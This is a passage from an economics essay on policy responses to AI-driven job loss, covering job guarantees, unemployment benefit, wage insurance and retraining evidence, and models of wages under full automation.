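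Participants' wellbeing seems to improve. *Teilhabewirkungen der Förderung nach § 16e und § 16i SGB II* (Schiele, Coban and colleagues, 2022) used 16,792 telephone interviews to compare participants with similar people outside the schemes. *Verbesserte gesundheitliche Lage durch „Teilhabe am Arbeitsmarkt"* (Schiele, Weik and Wenzig, 2025) later found better health among those with a subsidised job and coaching. Germany's previous programme, which ran from 2015, mainly raised life satisfaction. People who had been unemployed longest or were in poor health gained most, according to ZEW's *Government Measure Improves Quality of Life for the Long-Term Unemployed*. Matching participants with similar people can't rule out that job centres picked the more motivated candidates, but the results agree with those of a randomised trial in Austria.

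Less is known about whether participants later find ordinary work, because the main evaluation ended in 2023, before anyone had used up five years of subsidy. The shorter scheme, for people unemployed for at least two years, pays 75% of wages in the first year and 50% in the second. Two months after it ended, participants were about 36 percentage points more likely than similar people to have an unsubsidised job, according to research quoted by IHK (2024), the Berlin chamber of commerce. Kasrin and Tübbicke (2024), in *Das Instrument „Eingliederung von Langzeitarbeitslosen" im SGB II*, followed participants for up to 14 months after the subsidy and found that the effect lasted. But these participants were closer to being employable than those in the five-year scheme, and their employers had paid part of the wage from the start.

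The schemes depend on local budgets. The city of Hagen reported gains in employability and no sign that firms were replacing regular staff. But it said it planned no new places for 2025, when its budget for new measures was due to fall from €6.9 million to €4.4 million.

### A guaranteed job in Gramatneusiedl

Under a job guarantee, the state offers work to anyone who wants it, or to anyone unemployed for long enough. The best evidence from a rich country comes from Gramatneusiedl, an Austrian town that includes the old factory settlement of Marienthal. In the early 1930s the sociologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues documented how people there lost their sense of time and purpose after the factory closed.

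From October 2020 to March 2024, the regional employment service guaranteed a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner (2025) evaluated the programme, which they had helped to design, in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*. Participants trained for about eight weeks. Some then took ordinary jobs, for which the state paid all labour costs for three months and 66% for another nine. Most joined a new social enterprise, where they did gardening, carpentry, renovation and childcare, and could propose their own projects. Pay was the minimum in the relevant collective agreement, about €1,500 a month. People could refuse the job and keep their benefits, but everyone who finished the training and received an offer accepted it.

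To measure the effect, Kasy and Lehner sorted the first 62 people into similar pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to start four months before the other. In February 2021, when only the first group had begun work, its average income was €1,280 a month, compared with €888 in the group still waiting. The first group also felt more secure financially, more active and more recognised by others. The two groups did not differ measurably in anxiety, depression or physical health. The samples were small, and only 38 people gave their income.

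The guarantee had less effect on ordinary employment. The next table compares the participants with long-term unemployed people in similar towns over the three and a half years.

| Average days per person | Gramatneusiedl | Similar towns |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised jobs | 556 | 38 |
| Unsubsidised jobs | 198 | 169 |
| Self-employment | 17 | 8 |
| Registered unemployment | 275 | 717 |
| Outside the labour force | 201 | 314 |

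Participants worked 555 more days than the comparison group, but 518 of those days were in subsidised jobs. The extra 29 days in unsubsidised jobs suggest that the guarantee did not keep people out of such work. The figures end with the programme, so they don't show how participants fared afterwards.

The programme was cheap for one that paid full wages. The employment service and the benefits system together spent €1,092 a month per person in Gramatneusiedl, after subtracting the social enterprise's earnings, and €850 in the other towns. Kasy and Lehner estimate that about 30% of programme spending returned to the state as taxes and social insurance contributions. Programme spending was €731 a month higher per person in Gramatneusiedl than in the other towns. If 30% of that difference also returned to the state, it offset about €219 of the €242 increase in total spending. The true saving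 is smaller because some of those contributions entitle workers to pensions later.

### France's zero long-term unemployment areas

France tried to finance guaranteed jobs from these savings. In November 2016 it chose ten areas for a trial that began the following year. Anyone there who had been unemployed for over a year could get a permanent contract at the minimum wage, for as many hours as they wanted. Local non-profit companies employed them to do work that no existing business was doing, such as recycling, growing vegetables and running errands for old people.

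The founders argued that long-term unemployment already cost the state about as much, in benefits and lost taxes, as a minimum-wage job would. Government inspectors who reviewed the scheme in 2019 found much smaller savings, partly because many recruits had been receiving little or nothing in benefits. A guarantee attracts people who want work, including some with a working partner or no right to benefits, and hiring that group saves the government little. The companies also avoided competing with existing businesses, which left them with work that few customers would pay much for.

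### Public works in poorer countries

Governments in poorer countries use public works to provide income where there is hardly any unemployment insurance. In a 2005 law, India promised each rural household up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied a reform that made the payments more reliable and that the government introduced first in randomly chosen areas. In *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs* (2023), they found that the reform raised participating households' earnings by 14%. About 86% of the gain came from work outside the scheme, because private employers had to raise wages to compete. Private employment also rose, which can happen alongside higher wages where a few landowners do most of the hiring and had been holding wages down.

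Other programmes did worse. In Ivory Coast, Marianne Bertrand and colleagues (2017) studied young people who won seven-month road maintenance jobs in a lottery. Their earnings and wellbeing improved during the programme, but about a year later they were no more likely to have a job. Many would otherwise have been doing other work, so they gained less than their full wage. In Malawi, Kathleen Beegle and colleagues (2017) found that public works did not improve participants' food supply and may have made things worse for neighbours outside the programme.

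None of these trials separates the benefit of working from the benefit of the money. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues separated the two in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), an experiment with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. Some received paid work and others received the same money for doing almost nothing. Those who worked had better mental health, and two-thirds of them said they would work for a time without pay. Refugees who are not allowed to take ordinary jobs may value work more than most people do, but the result suggests that cash does not fully replace work for some people.

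### Objections to guaranteed jobs

Critics say guaranteed jobs will be make-work. The Goodman Institute's *Negative Case Against a Federal Jobs Program* (2024) holds that the only socially useful purpose of work is to produce things people want to consume, and it also rejects public jobs as a remedy for jobs lost to robots. Pavlina Tcherneva, a leading advocate of the guarantee, replies in *After the Wreckage* (2026) that there is plenty of useful work in care, housing and flood control. She blames the failings of past programmes on short-term and inadequate funding.

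Tcherneva is surely right that such work exists, but a job guarantee has to provide it in the right place for whoever applies. Nurseries and care homes need reliable staff whom they have chosen, in good years as well as bad. A programme that grows in a slump and shrinks in a boom would take their staff away when workers are scarce. Tcherneva now wants the guarantee to be permanent and closely tied to public services. That would deal with this problem, but it would also make the guarantee harder to distinguish from hiring more public employees.

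Guaranteed jobs could also take business or workers from private firms. If each guaranteed job in Gramatneusiedl had destroyed an ordinary one, short-term unemployment there would have risen from about 3% to 4.5%. Kasy and Lehner found no such rise. Total unemployment fell by about a percentage point relative to similar towns, though this could be chance. People in their first nine months of unemployment did not stop looking for work in order to qualify, and they found jobs faster than people in the similar towns.

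Those results depend on pay. The Austrian jobs paid less than half the average local wage, so few people would have left an ordinary job for one. Tcherneva wants a guarantee generous enough that private employers must improve pay and conditions or lose staff. Where employers have been underpaying people, as in rural India, that could raise wages without reducing employment. Elsewhere it could make viable jobs non-viable. Before the $9 machine arrived, the supermarket could pay its cashier at most $18 an hour. If the state had offered $25 then, the cashier's reservation wage would have risen above $18 and the job would have disappeared, even with no machine to do it.

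### Pressley's resolution and AI

On 17 September 2026 Ayanna Pressley, a Democratic member of Congress from Massachusetts, reintroduced a resolution for a federal job guarantee, which she first proposed in 2021. It calls for an enforceable legal right to a good job, with federal funding and local management. The work would include caring for children and old people, building transit systems and protecting the environment, according to *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026), from Pressley's office. Pressley describes the guarantee as an unfinished demand of the civil rights movement and a protection against recessions, and expects it to push low-wage employers to pay more.

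The jobs would pay at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). The previous version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recognizing the duty of the Federal Government to create a Federal job guarantee* (2024), set the same minimum and added health insurance, paid leave and a pension. It ruled out displacing existing public employees and mentioned automation only in a list of new challenges for workers. It expressed the opinion of the House, so passing it would not have funded any jobs.

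At $25 an hour, a full-time job costs $52,000 a year in wages alone. Glasner and Ozimek's plan implies that the median American wage was $20 in 2024, so the guaranteed job would probably pay about as much as a typical job, or more. Millions of employed people might apply. An older American proposal, described in The Nation's *The Job Guarantee*, would have paid only the federal minimum wage plus benefits, which would have attracted far fewer employed people but left many participants poor.

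Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, also supports public jobs as a response to AI. In *On AI* (Sperling, 2026), he argues that cash payments to everyone would leave people without the purpose and bargaining power that come from full employment, and would use up money that could create jobs in care and education. He notes that Franklin Roosevelt chose public jobs in the 1930s although his aides told him that sending cheques could be much cheaper. Voters seem to agree with him. In a poll quoted in *AI could destroy the labor market* (Bruenig, 2026), 54% of Americans wanted the response to AI unemployment to be well-paid jobs, and 17% favoured direct income support. Bruenig himself doubts that AI calls for new kinds of policy.

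Brookings' *Replacing work with work* argues that public works for people displaced by automation should count as a success if they keep people included in society, even if few return to private firms. That standard is reasonable for a 60-year-old whose trade has gone, but a 25-year-old clerk could spend three years in a guaranteed job without learning another trade. In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Michael Solon and former senator Phil Gramm oppose new government support for workers displaced by AI, warning that safety nets could leave millions idle. That criticism applies less to a job guarantee than to cash, since people have to work for the money, but a guarantee could still keep them from more productive jobs.

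A bill introduced in August 2026 by Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues would tax large AI companies and give the money to states, cities, non-profits and unions to create jobs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Casar's office. The bill would not guarantee everyone a job. The tax on AI revenue would start at 3% and rise with unemployment, as Osmonbekov reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). At the starting rate, each $100 billion of revenue would raise $3 billion, which would fund fewer than 60,000 full-time jobs at Pressley's wage. The programme could respond to mass unemployment only if AI revenue or the tax rate were many times higher.

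Congress could also start with pilot programmes. The *Federal Jobs Guarantee Development Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Bonnie Watson Coleman, would have the Labor Department fund them. If the pilots paid different wages in different places, researchers could measure how many people leave ordinary jobs at each wage, which they could not do in the Austrian trial.

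## Insurance for people who lose their jobs

Wage subsidies and guaranteed jobs support work that no employer would fully pay for. A government can instead let such jobs end and give temporary help to the people who held them. Unlike furlough, this help does not require anyone to stay with their old employer. Unemployment benefit supports people while they look for work, wage insurance makes up part of the difference if they take a lower-paid job, and retraining prepares them for different work.

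### How generous unemployment benefit should be

Benefits let people who lose their jobs keep their spending closer to its old level. But they also reduce the income people lose by staying out of work, so some people search less hard or hold out for a better job.

In 1978 the economist Martin Baily worked out a rule for balancing these effects, and in 2006 Raj Chetty showed that it holds under much broader conditions. Suppose a 1% rise in benefits makes people take 0.4% longer to find work. Giving claimants another $100 then costs the government $140. The other $40 pays for extra weeks out of work, and it has no value under the rule because those people could have been earning instead. The increase is worthwhile only if $100 does at least as much good for the unemployed as $140 would have done for the taxpayers.

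An extra dollar does more good for someone who has had to cut back. The best level of benefit is therefore roughly the one at which

γ × d = ε

Here d is the proportion by which spending falls when someone loses a job. Risk aversion, γ, is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar rises when spending falls by 1%. The elasticity, ε, is the percentage by which time out of work lengthens when benefits rise by 1%. Higher benefits reduce d, so the government should raise them until the two sides are equal.

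Jonathan Gruber estimated d in *The Consumption Smoothing Benefits of Unemployment Insurance* (1997). Without benefits, Americans who lost their jobs would have cut their spending on food by about 22%. Each 10% of old pay that benefits replaced made the cut about 2.7 percentage points smaller. With those figures, the rule becomes

best share of old pay to replace = (0.222 − ε ÷ γ) ÷ 0.265

The table shows the answer for two elasticities, the second a third lower than the first.

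| Elasticity (ε) | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 | Risk aversion of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 3% | 30% | 43% |
| 0.29 | 29% | 47% | 56% |

*Disemployment Effects of Unemployment Insurance* (Cohen and Ganong, 2024) combined the results of 57 earlier studies and found that statistically significant results were eight times more likely to be published, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute. The published average therefore exaggerated how much benefits lengthen unemployment, and correcting for this bias cut the elasticity by a third. Calculations based on the fall in spending had typically put the best replacement rate near zero. With the corrected estimates, Cohen and Ganong put it at 28% for the United States.

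Many Americans receive higher benefits than that. In one large group of displaced workers, people had earned an average of about $11,900 a quarter, and a typical benefit was about $5,000, or 42%. But the table shows that a small change in risk aversion changes the result as much as correcting for publication bias does, and economists don't agree on how risk-averse people are. The 28% figure is therefore stronger evidence for benefits well above zero than for benefits below 42%.

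Benefits might also do less harm when jobs are scarce, because someone else can take a vacancy that a claimant turns down. But Cohen and Ganong could not rule out that the effect on the whole economy is as large as the effect on individuals. *Resilient by Design*, a proposal for supporting workers through the adoption of AI, argues that the effects on job search are usually limited, and would matter less if AI made jobs permanently scarce.

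### How wage insurance works

Unemployment benefit stops when someone takes a job, whereas wage insurance starts then. The payment is

insurance payment = share covered × (old wage − new wage)

The American scheme for workers displaced by trade paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 a year to $40,000 received $5,000 a year. Total payments could not exceed $10,000, and the new job could not pay more than $50,000. The next table applies these rules to people who used to earn $50,000 and found work quickly.

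| New wage | Income including insurance, first year | Total insurance | When payments stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | $47,500 | $5,000 | After 2 years |
| $40,000 | $45,000 | $10,000 | After 2 years |
| $30,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | After 1 year |
| $25,000 | $35,000 | $10,000 | After about 10 months |

The limit on payments mattered most to people with the largest losses, but 85% of recipients never reached it. The limit on the new wage would matter more for office workers displaced by AI. For example, a programmer whose pay fell from $120,000 to $70,000 would get nothing because the new wage would be above the limit.

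This payment depends on what the worker used to earn, unlike a lasting top-up for low wages. It encourages people to accept jobs they would otherwise refuse. Someone who used to earn $50,000 and wants at least $46,000 could accept $42,000, because insurance would add the other $4,000. In practice, the lowest wage this worker would accept should fall by less than $4,000, because people know the payments will end.

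The scheme also rewarded workers for finding a job quickly. The two years began when a worker found a job or ran out of ordinary unemployment benefit, whichever came first. In most states benefits lasted 26 weeks, so someone who took a year to find work had only about eighteen months of insurance left. People may therefore rush into unsuitable jobs and still be badly paid when the insurance stops.

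### The evidence from workers displaced by trade

From 1962 to 2022, the Trade Adjustment Assistance programme (TAA) helped Americans who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It paid for their retraining and extended their unemployment benefit for up to three years, as long as they trained. From 2009, workers aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance instead, without having to train.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) used the age limit to measure the effect of this choice. People who lose their jobs just after turning 50 should otherwise be much like those who lose them just before. But disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. The researchers therefore measured how outcomes changed at 50 among workers whose TAA applications the government had rejected, and subtracted that change from their estimate.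 They had records for 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms, and concentrated on workplaces where staff were likely to know about the insurance.

In the first two years, eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job than ineligible workers. After four years, the ineligible workers had caught up.

| Outcome over four years | Workers just too young | Effect of being eligible |
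|---|---|---|
| Total earnings, before any insurance | $68,630 | More than $18,000 higher |
| Length of first spell out of work | About 18 months | 3 months shorter |
| Share who found a job | 80% | No measurable change |
| First pay in new job, compared with old | 62% | No significant change |

Workers gained mainly by returning to work sooner. They did not end up in worse jobs, although the insurance should have made them less choosy. Hyman and colleagues think this is because employers offer less to people who have been out of work for longer, so returning quickly offset the effect of being less choosy. The insurance also did not lead more people to change industry or move, which its supporters had hoped it would do.

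The government gained more from the insurance than it spent. It spent about $3,100 per eligible worker, including administration, and gained about $10,800, slightly more than half from lower spending on unemployment benefit and the rest from extra income tax. A country whose benefits run out after 26 weeks would save less, since workers would have received no benefit in many of the extra weeks they worked. But the extra tax alone, roughly $5,000, would still have covered the cost.

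The estimated three-month reduction in the first spell out of work is uncertain. The true figure could plausibly be anything from three weeks to five months, and the study's own job-search model predicts only about half the estimate. The scheme was also small. About 30,000 people received an average of $5,600 between 2009 and 2021, and fewer than 0.3% of people claiming unemployment benefit were eligible. If it covered millions, eligible workers might take jobs that others would have filled, and employers might capture part of the money by offering less pay. Employers couldn't do this in the small scheme because they didn't know who was eligible.

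Other countries' schemes did less well, mostly because few people used them. A Canadian trial covered 75% of the gap between old and new wages for two years, but participants had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. More than 40% of the eligible Americans who went back to work took longer than that. Germany covered 50% of the gap in the first year and 30% in the second for workers over 50, but people had to apply before starting the new job. These rules excluded many of the people who needed the insurance most.

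### What retraining adds

Someone who enters training may give up a year or more of earnings before any gain in pay. In *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (2005), Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan studied people in Washington State who had lost their jobs in the early 1990s. A year of college courses raised long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. Technical, mathematics and science courses raised them by 14% for men and 29% for women, while other courses added little or nothing.

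Suppose a displaced clerk could earn $30,000 now, and a year's training costs $5,000 in fees. If the clerk trains and later earns 9% more, the gain is $2,700 a year. Recovering the $35,000 in fees and lost wages takes thirteen years, which makes training a good investment at 25 but a poor one at 55. If the clerk would have spent the year unemployed anyway, training costs only the fees and pays for itself in two years. Training therefore costs least when jobs are scarce, but it pays off only if jobs become easier to find later.

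Studies of TAA's training conflict. An official evaluation completed in 2012 found that participants earned less over four years than similar unemployed people. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) followed workers for ten years and found that those the government approved earned about $50,000 more in total than those it rejected. Hyman's comparison is more convincing because whether a worker's case went to a lenient or a strict official was close to chance. But the yearly gain had disappeared by the tenth year, perhaps because the new skills had also become outdated.

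Workers valued the benefits of TAA's training at $2.70 for each dollar of net cost, according to figures that Hyman and colleagues cite. The equivalent for unemployment benefit is between 40 cents and $1, and other adult training has often had modest benefits for its cost. Wage insurance did better than any of these, since it had no net cost. But an earlier study, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), used data from Virginia and suggested that wage insurance and TAA's training might have similar long-run effects on workers' employment and earnings.

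Training also fails if there are no suitable jobs nearby. *Adjusting to Automation*, by Meyers and Besanko, found that only 37% of TAA's trainees got work in the occupation they had trained for. Programmes that work with employers in one industry have done better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), by Katz and colleagues, reviewed randomised trials of such programmes and found substantial, lasting gains in earnings. But these programmes accept only applicants who seem likely to succeed, so they might do less for people who struggle in a classroom.

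A new American organisation, RAISE US, is trying a similar approach for workers affected by AI. Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former governor of Indiana, founded it with more than $500 million. Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that it will start in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah and try to connect schools more closely with employers. TAA spent about $27,000 on each participant between 2009 and 2022. At that price, $500 million would support fewer than 19,000 people, so the organisation will have to contribute mainly by finding out what works.

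### Proposals for AI

The economist Robert Litan, who has been proposing wage insurance since the 1980s, published a costed scheme for workers affected by AI in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (autumn 2026). The case for it draws on many earlier, similar plans. *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring* (Brookings, 2005), by Litan, Lael Brainard and Nicholas Warren, proposed paying permanently displaced full-time workers who found a worse-paid job half the difference in wages. Payments would have lasted two years and been capped at $10,000 a year. The scheme would have cost about $3.5 billion a year, and that annual cost is about twenty times what TAA's wage insurance paid out in its first twelve years.

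Litan (2016), in *Wage insurance*, suggested funding wage insurance through a small addition to the federal unemployment tax on employers. Firms pay that tax on people but not on machines, so an employer that replaced its whole staff with software would stop contributing, while one that kept its staff would pay more. The insurance would also do nothing for people who never found another job.

Equitable Growth, a Washington think tank, puts more emphasis on the existing system. Its *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) argues that governments should help workers now, even though nobody knows how many jobs AI will displace or how fast. American unemployment insurance replaces part of the wages of people who lose a job through no fault of their own, usually for up to six months. Payroll taxes fund most of it. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone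 Is Not Enough in the AI Era* (2026) questions whether the programme could cope with widespread job losses. Equitable Growth also points out that it excludes contractors, people looking for a first job and people returning to work after a break.

Closing those gaps would help workers whatever the reason they lost their jobs, but it would require more money from the same payroll taxes. People who have never had a job are also hard to insure. AI seems so far to have reduced hiring of young people more than it has caused layoffs, and a graduate who can't find a first office job has no lost wage to replace.

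Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, wants unions to run part of the system. People who lost their jobs could choose between the state's fund and one run by a union or other certified workers' organisation. The fund would pay benefits, help them look for work and arrange retraining. Employers and workers would contribute through payroll, the federal government would add a subsidy, and union funds could charge more for extra services. In a poll by the Center for Shared AI Prosperity and Blue Rose Research, at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments for and against it.

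Unions know their trades and may give better advice than a state office, but they now represent only about one in ten American workers. Hertel-Fernandez says he hopes the scheme will help them recruit. Changing who runs a fund doesn't make benefits higher or longer, which is the scheme's weakest point as insurance and the reason he also wants broader reforms of unemployment insurance. If people in threatened occupations chose union funds while people in safe ones stayed with the state, the state would have to transfer more to the union funds than their members had contributed, or those funds would run short.

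### Whether the cause of job loss should matter

Some proposals would help only workers displaced by AI. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* (2026), for example, includes federal wage insurance for older workers whose pay falls because of AI, as well as a national minimum for unemployment benefit. A narrow scheme costs less and can offer more to each person. It can also support people for longer if their occupation is disappearing, since they need longer support more than people waiting for a slump to end.

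Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) shows how hard it is to establish the cause of a layoff. Officials had to decide whether imports had caused each one. They could demand confidential records from the firm, but still needed a lot of judgement to separate the effects of trade from those of automation, because both often affected the same factory at the same time. They approved about 61% of applications. Equitable Growth (2026) reviewed the programme's history and concluded that it failed to reach many of the workers it was meant to help. It recommends faster help on a scale that matches the number of people displaced.

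AI would be harder to identify than imports as the cause of a layoff. Suppose an insurer buys AI software and dismisses ten clerks, while a rival without the software loses customers to the first insurer and also dismisses ten. AI caused both sets of layoffs, but an inspector would find the software only at the first insurer. If workers got higher benefits when AI was found responsible, they would want to blame it, and so would employers looking for an excuse. Employers who had to pay for the benefits would deny that AI was responsible.

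The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* (2026) argues against a version of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) for programmers and for repairing ordinary unemployment insurance instead. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* (2026) also supports helping people who lose a job, whatever the reason. This seems the better way to pay individuals, because a clerk owes the same rent whatever caused the job loss, and wage insurance already pays the most to those whose pay falls furthest, up to its limit.

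Governments still need to know how many jobs AI is displacing, even if no individual payment depends on that number. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends better tracking of AI use and of people's moves between jobs. It also explores an assistance programme for automation. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) also treats measurement as a first step. With this data, a government could offer longer benefits or more training to everyone in an occupation that was shrinking nationally, without investigating each layoff.

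### If no comparable job returns

Temporary insurance works best if the loss is temporary. A worker whose pay falls from $50,000 to $40,000 a year fifteen years before retirement, and never recovers, loses $150,000 in total. The American scheme would have covered $10,000 of that. A cashier whose work is worth less than the minimum wage everywhere would receive no wage insurance, because it tops up the pay from a new job and no employer could legally hire the cashier for what the work is worth. Unemployment benefit would help at first and then run out.

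Making the payments permanent would strain the funding, because people in work have to pay for people out of it. If everyone without a job received benefits, the necessary contribution would be

contribution, as a share of pay = share of old pay replaced × unemployed ÷ employed

Benefits at 42% of pay require a contribution of about 1.8% of wages when unemployment is 4%, 10.5% when it is 20%, and 28% when it is 40%. If employers paid it, a 10.5% contribution would add $1.26 to the cost of an hour's work at $12, which would make some of the remaining jobs non-viable and raise the contribution again. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) notes that unemployment insurance funds are often short of money already. Employers that dismiss more people usually pay higher contributions, but only up to a ceiling, so the firms that cut the most jobs may not cover the cost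 of the benefits.

*Resilient by Design* proposes longer-lasting benefits, retraining and wage insurance for displaced workers if AI raises unemployment only briefly. If joblessness becomes widespread and lasting, it proposes that the government guarantee incomes instead and put less effort into getting people back to work.

It is hard to know when to switch, because the first year of a lasting decline may look much like a slump. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, who studied how AI might affect the federal budget, therefore see particular value in policies that would work under many outcomes. If benefits lengthen automatically while unemployment stays high, no one has to forecast whether the decline will last. But if unemployment never came down, the benefits would never end, and the government would be paying people an income without work and calling it insurance.

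## When wages fall below the cost of living

Insurance and retraining help only if most people can eventually earn a living again. They can't if their work is worth less than it costs to keep them alive. Suppose a person working full-time needs $8 an hour to pay for food, housing and other essentials, and machines have cut the value of unskilled work to $5 an hour everywhere. If the government abolished the minimum wage, unskilled workers who wanted a job at $5 an hour could find one, but they would still earn $3 an hour less than they need.

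The problem would show up partly as low pay and partly as unemployment. The economist Fabio D'Orlando argues that wages cannot fall below subsistence, so cheap robots could cause lasting mass unemployment. This is true for people with no other income, who can't keep working for less than it costs to eat. But someone with a pension, a working partner or the kind of subsidy Wicksell proposed might accept $5.

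### The comparison with horses

Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that people would lose their central role in production, as horses did when tractors arrived. For centuries before tractors, new technology had kept horses in work. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a horse can pull about fifty times as much in a canal boat as on a cart, but canals made transport so cheap that demand for it soared, and overall demand for horses did not fall. Railways then drove out long-distance coaches. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But people and goods still had to get to and from the station, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

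Unlike earlier technologies, the internal combustion engine could eventually replace horses in nearly all their jobs, and the horse population collapsed. In 1900, a long record of evidence would have supported the prediction that horses would always find new work.

Some economists reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than anyone else would. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles of goods, and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but it gives up 10 ton-miles for each acre it ploughs. The horse gives up only 5, so it has the comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer with three acres to plough each day can put the horse on one of them, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. If haulage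 pays 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse earns the farmer $1 a day. If the horse costs $1.50 a day to keep, the farmer is better off without it.

Comparative advantage guarantees that people will have something useful to do, but not that it will pay enough to live on. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, points out that it is compatible with arbitrarily low wages. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, explain that the analogy with international trade is misleading because trade theory takes each country's workforce as given, whether or not its output covers the cost of maintaining it.

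Machines also make goods cheaper, which lowers the wage people need. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930 as tractors spread. But a horse also needed a stable, a vet and the farmer's time, and these probably did not get much cheaper. People could have a similar problem with housing if food and entertainment become almost free but rent does not.

The comparison is weaker in other respects because people, unlike horses, own land and companies, vote for benefits, and may choose to spend their money on one another's work. Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026) argues that demand for human labour can reach zero only if no spending pays for human work at any point in the supply chain. Suppose AI takes over 85% of the economy, and the other 15% of spending goes on things such as elderly care and live music, in which human labour makes up at least 30% of the value. Workers would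 still receive at least 4.5% of all income (15% × 30%).

That is more than zero, but the wage also has to cover the cost of living. If workers receive about 60% of income today, a fall in that share to 4.5% would reduce their total pay unless the economy grew to more than thirteen times its current size.

The share could be higher if people value human work for its own sake. Economic Forces cites research that attributes more than three-quarters of the long shift in spending towards services to rising incomes, and the rest to changing prices. It also describes an experiment in which exclusivity raised the value of human-made art by 44% and of AI-made art by 21%. The economist Philip Trammell doubts that such preferences would protect workers for ever, because AI would keep inventing products that compete with human services. He compares those services to the original Coca-Cola, whose share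 of the soda market fell from half to less than a fifth as other drinks appeared.

Korinek and Juelfs use the term "nostalgic" for jobs that survive because customers want a person to do them. Such jobs last only if customers can tell a person's work from a machine's, still prefer the person when the machine is better, and can afford to pay. Similarly, racing and pony rides still need horses, but they never replaced the work horses lost on farms.

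### What full automation would do to wages

Economists disagree about wages under full automation mainly because they make different assumptions about what would be scarce. Barnett concentrates on land and energy. Once artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every job, exists, each copy of it is in effect another worker. If workers and equipment multiply while the supply of land stays fixed, each worker has less land to work with, and so adds less to output. In Barnett's model,

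wage after ÷ wage before = growth in technology ÷ (growth in workers and equipment)^(land's share of income)

Suppose land receives 10% of income. If the amount of equipment and the total number of human and artificial workers both grow a thousandfold, wages halve. Technology that made everything twice as productive would cancel the fall.

Barnett thinks technology could keep up for many years, since AI would also do research. But it could not do so forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Wages could also fall early on if AI spreads faster than factories and railways can expand.

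Before the Industrial Revolution, hunger set a floor under wages. When people could not feed themselves, the population shrank until labour was scarce enough for pay to recover. AGI would remove that floor, because AI could replace the lost workers. Wages could then fall to the cost of running the AI, which might need much less energy than a person to do the same job. In Barnett's most extreme scenario, computers compete with farms for land and make food too expensive for anyone who lives on wages.

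Trammell, in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, shows that the effect depends heavily on returns to scale, meaning what happens to output when labour and equipment both double. If output doubles too, adding robots that substitute perfectly for workers is like adding more people and proportionately more equipment, and there is no general reason for pay to fall. The table shows the effect on wages when equipment is plentiful and people's own productivity stays the same.

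| When labour and equipment double, output | Machines and people still complement each other a little | Machines replace people perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Less than doubles | Wages could rise or fall | Wages fall |
| Doubles | Wages rise | Wages could rise or fall |
| More than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Trammell thinks the middle row fits the economy reasonably well for now, because only a small share of income goes to the owners of natural resources. In a reply to the essay, Barnett agreed with him about the conditions but thought those that lead to wages below subsistence were fairly plausible.

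Trammell also describes a way for wages to fall without any shortage of land. Investors can buy equipment for people to use, such as ovens for cooks, or put the money into production that needs no people. As automated production becomes more profitable, they buy fewer ovens, and each cook produces less. If equipment earns a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, Trammell's equations imply that

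wage after ÷ wage before = growth in people's productivity ÷ √(growth in productivity of automated production)

If automated production improves by 10% a year and people's productivity by 2%, wages fall by nearly 3% a year and halve in about 25 years. Wages would hold steady only if technology that helps people improved about half as fast as technology that replaces them.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about pay. He assumes that AI can do any job with enough compute, or computing capacity, and that compute is limited at any one time but keeps growing. A person's work is then worth the compute it saves:

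wage = compute needed to do the person's work × value of a unit of compute

If replacing a cashier for an hour takes compute that could otherwise produce $9 of output, the cashier earns $9. AI eventually does all the work that must expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing energy and running factories. Some work outside this group, such as hospitality and live performance, may remain entirely human, but only as long as people do it for less than the compute would cost.

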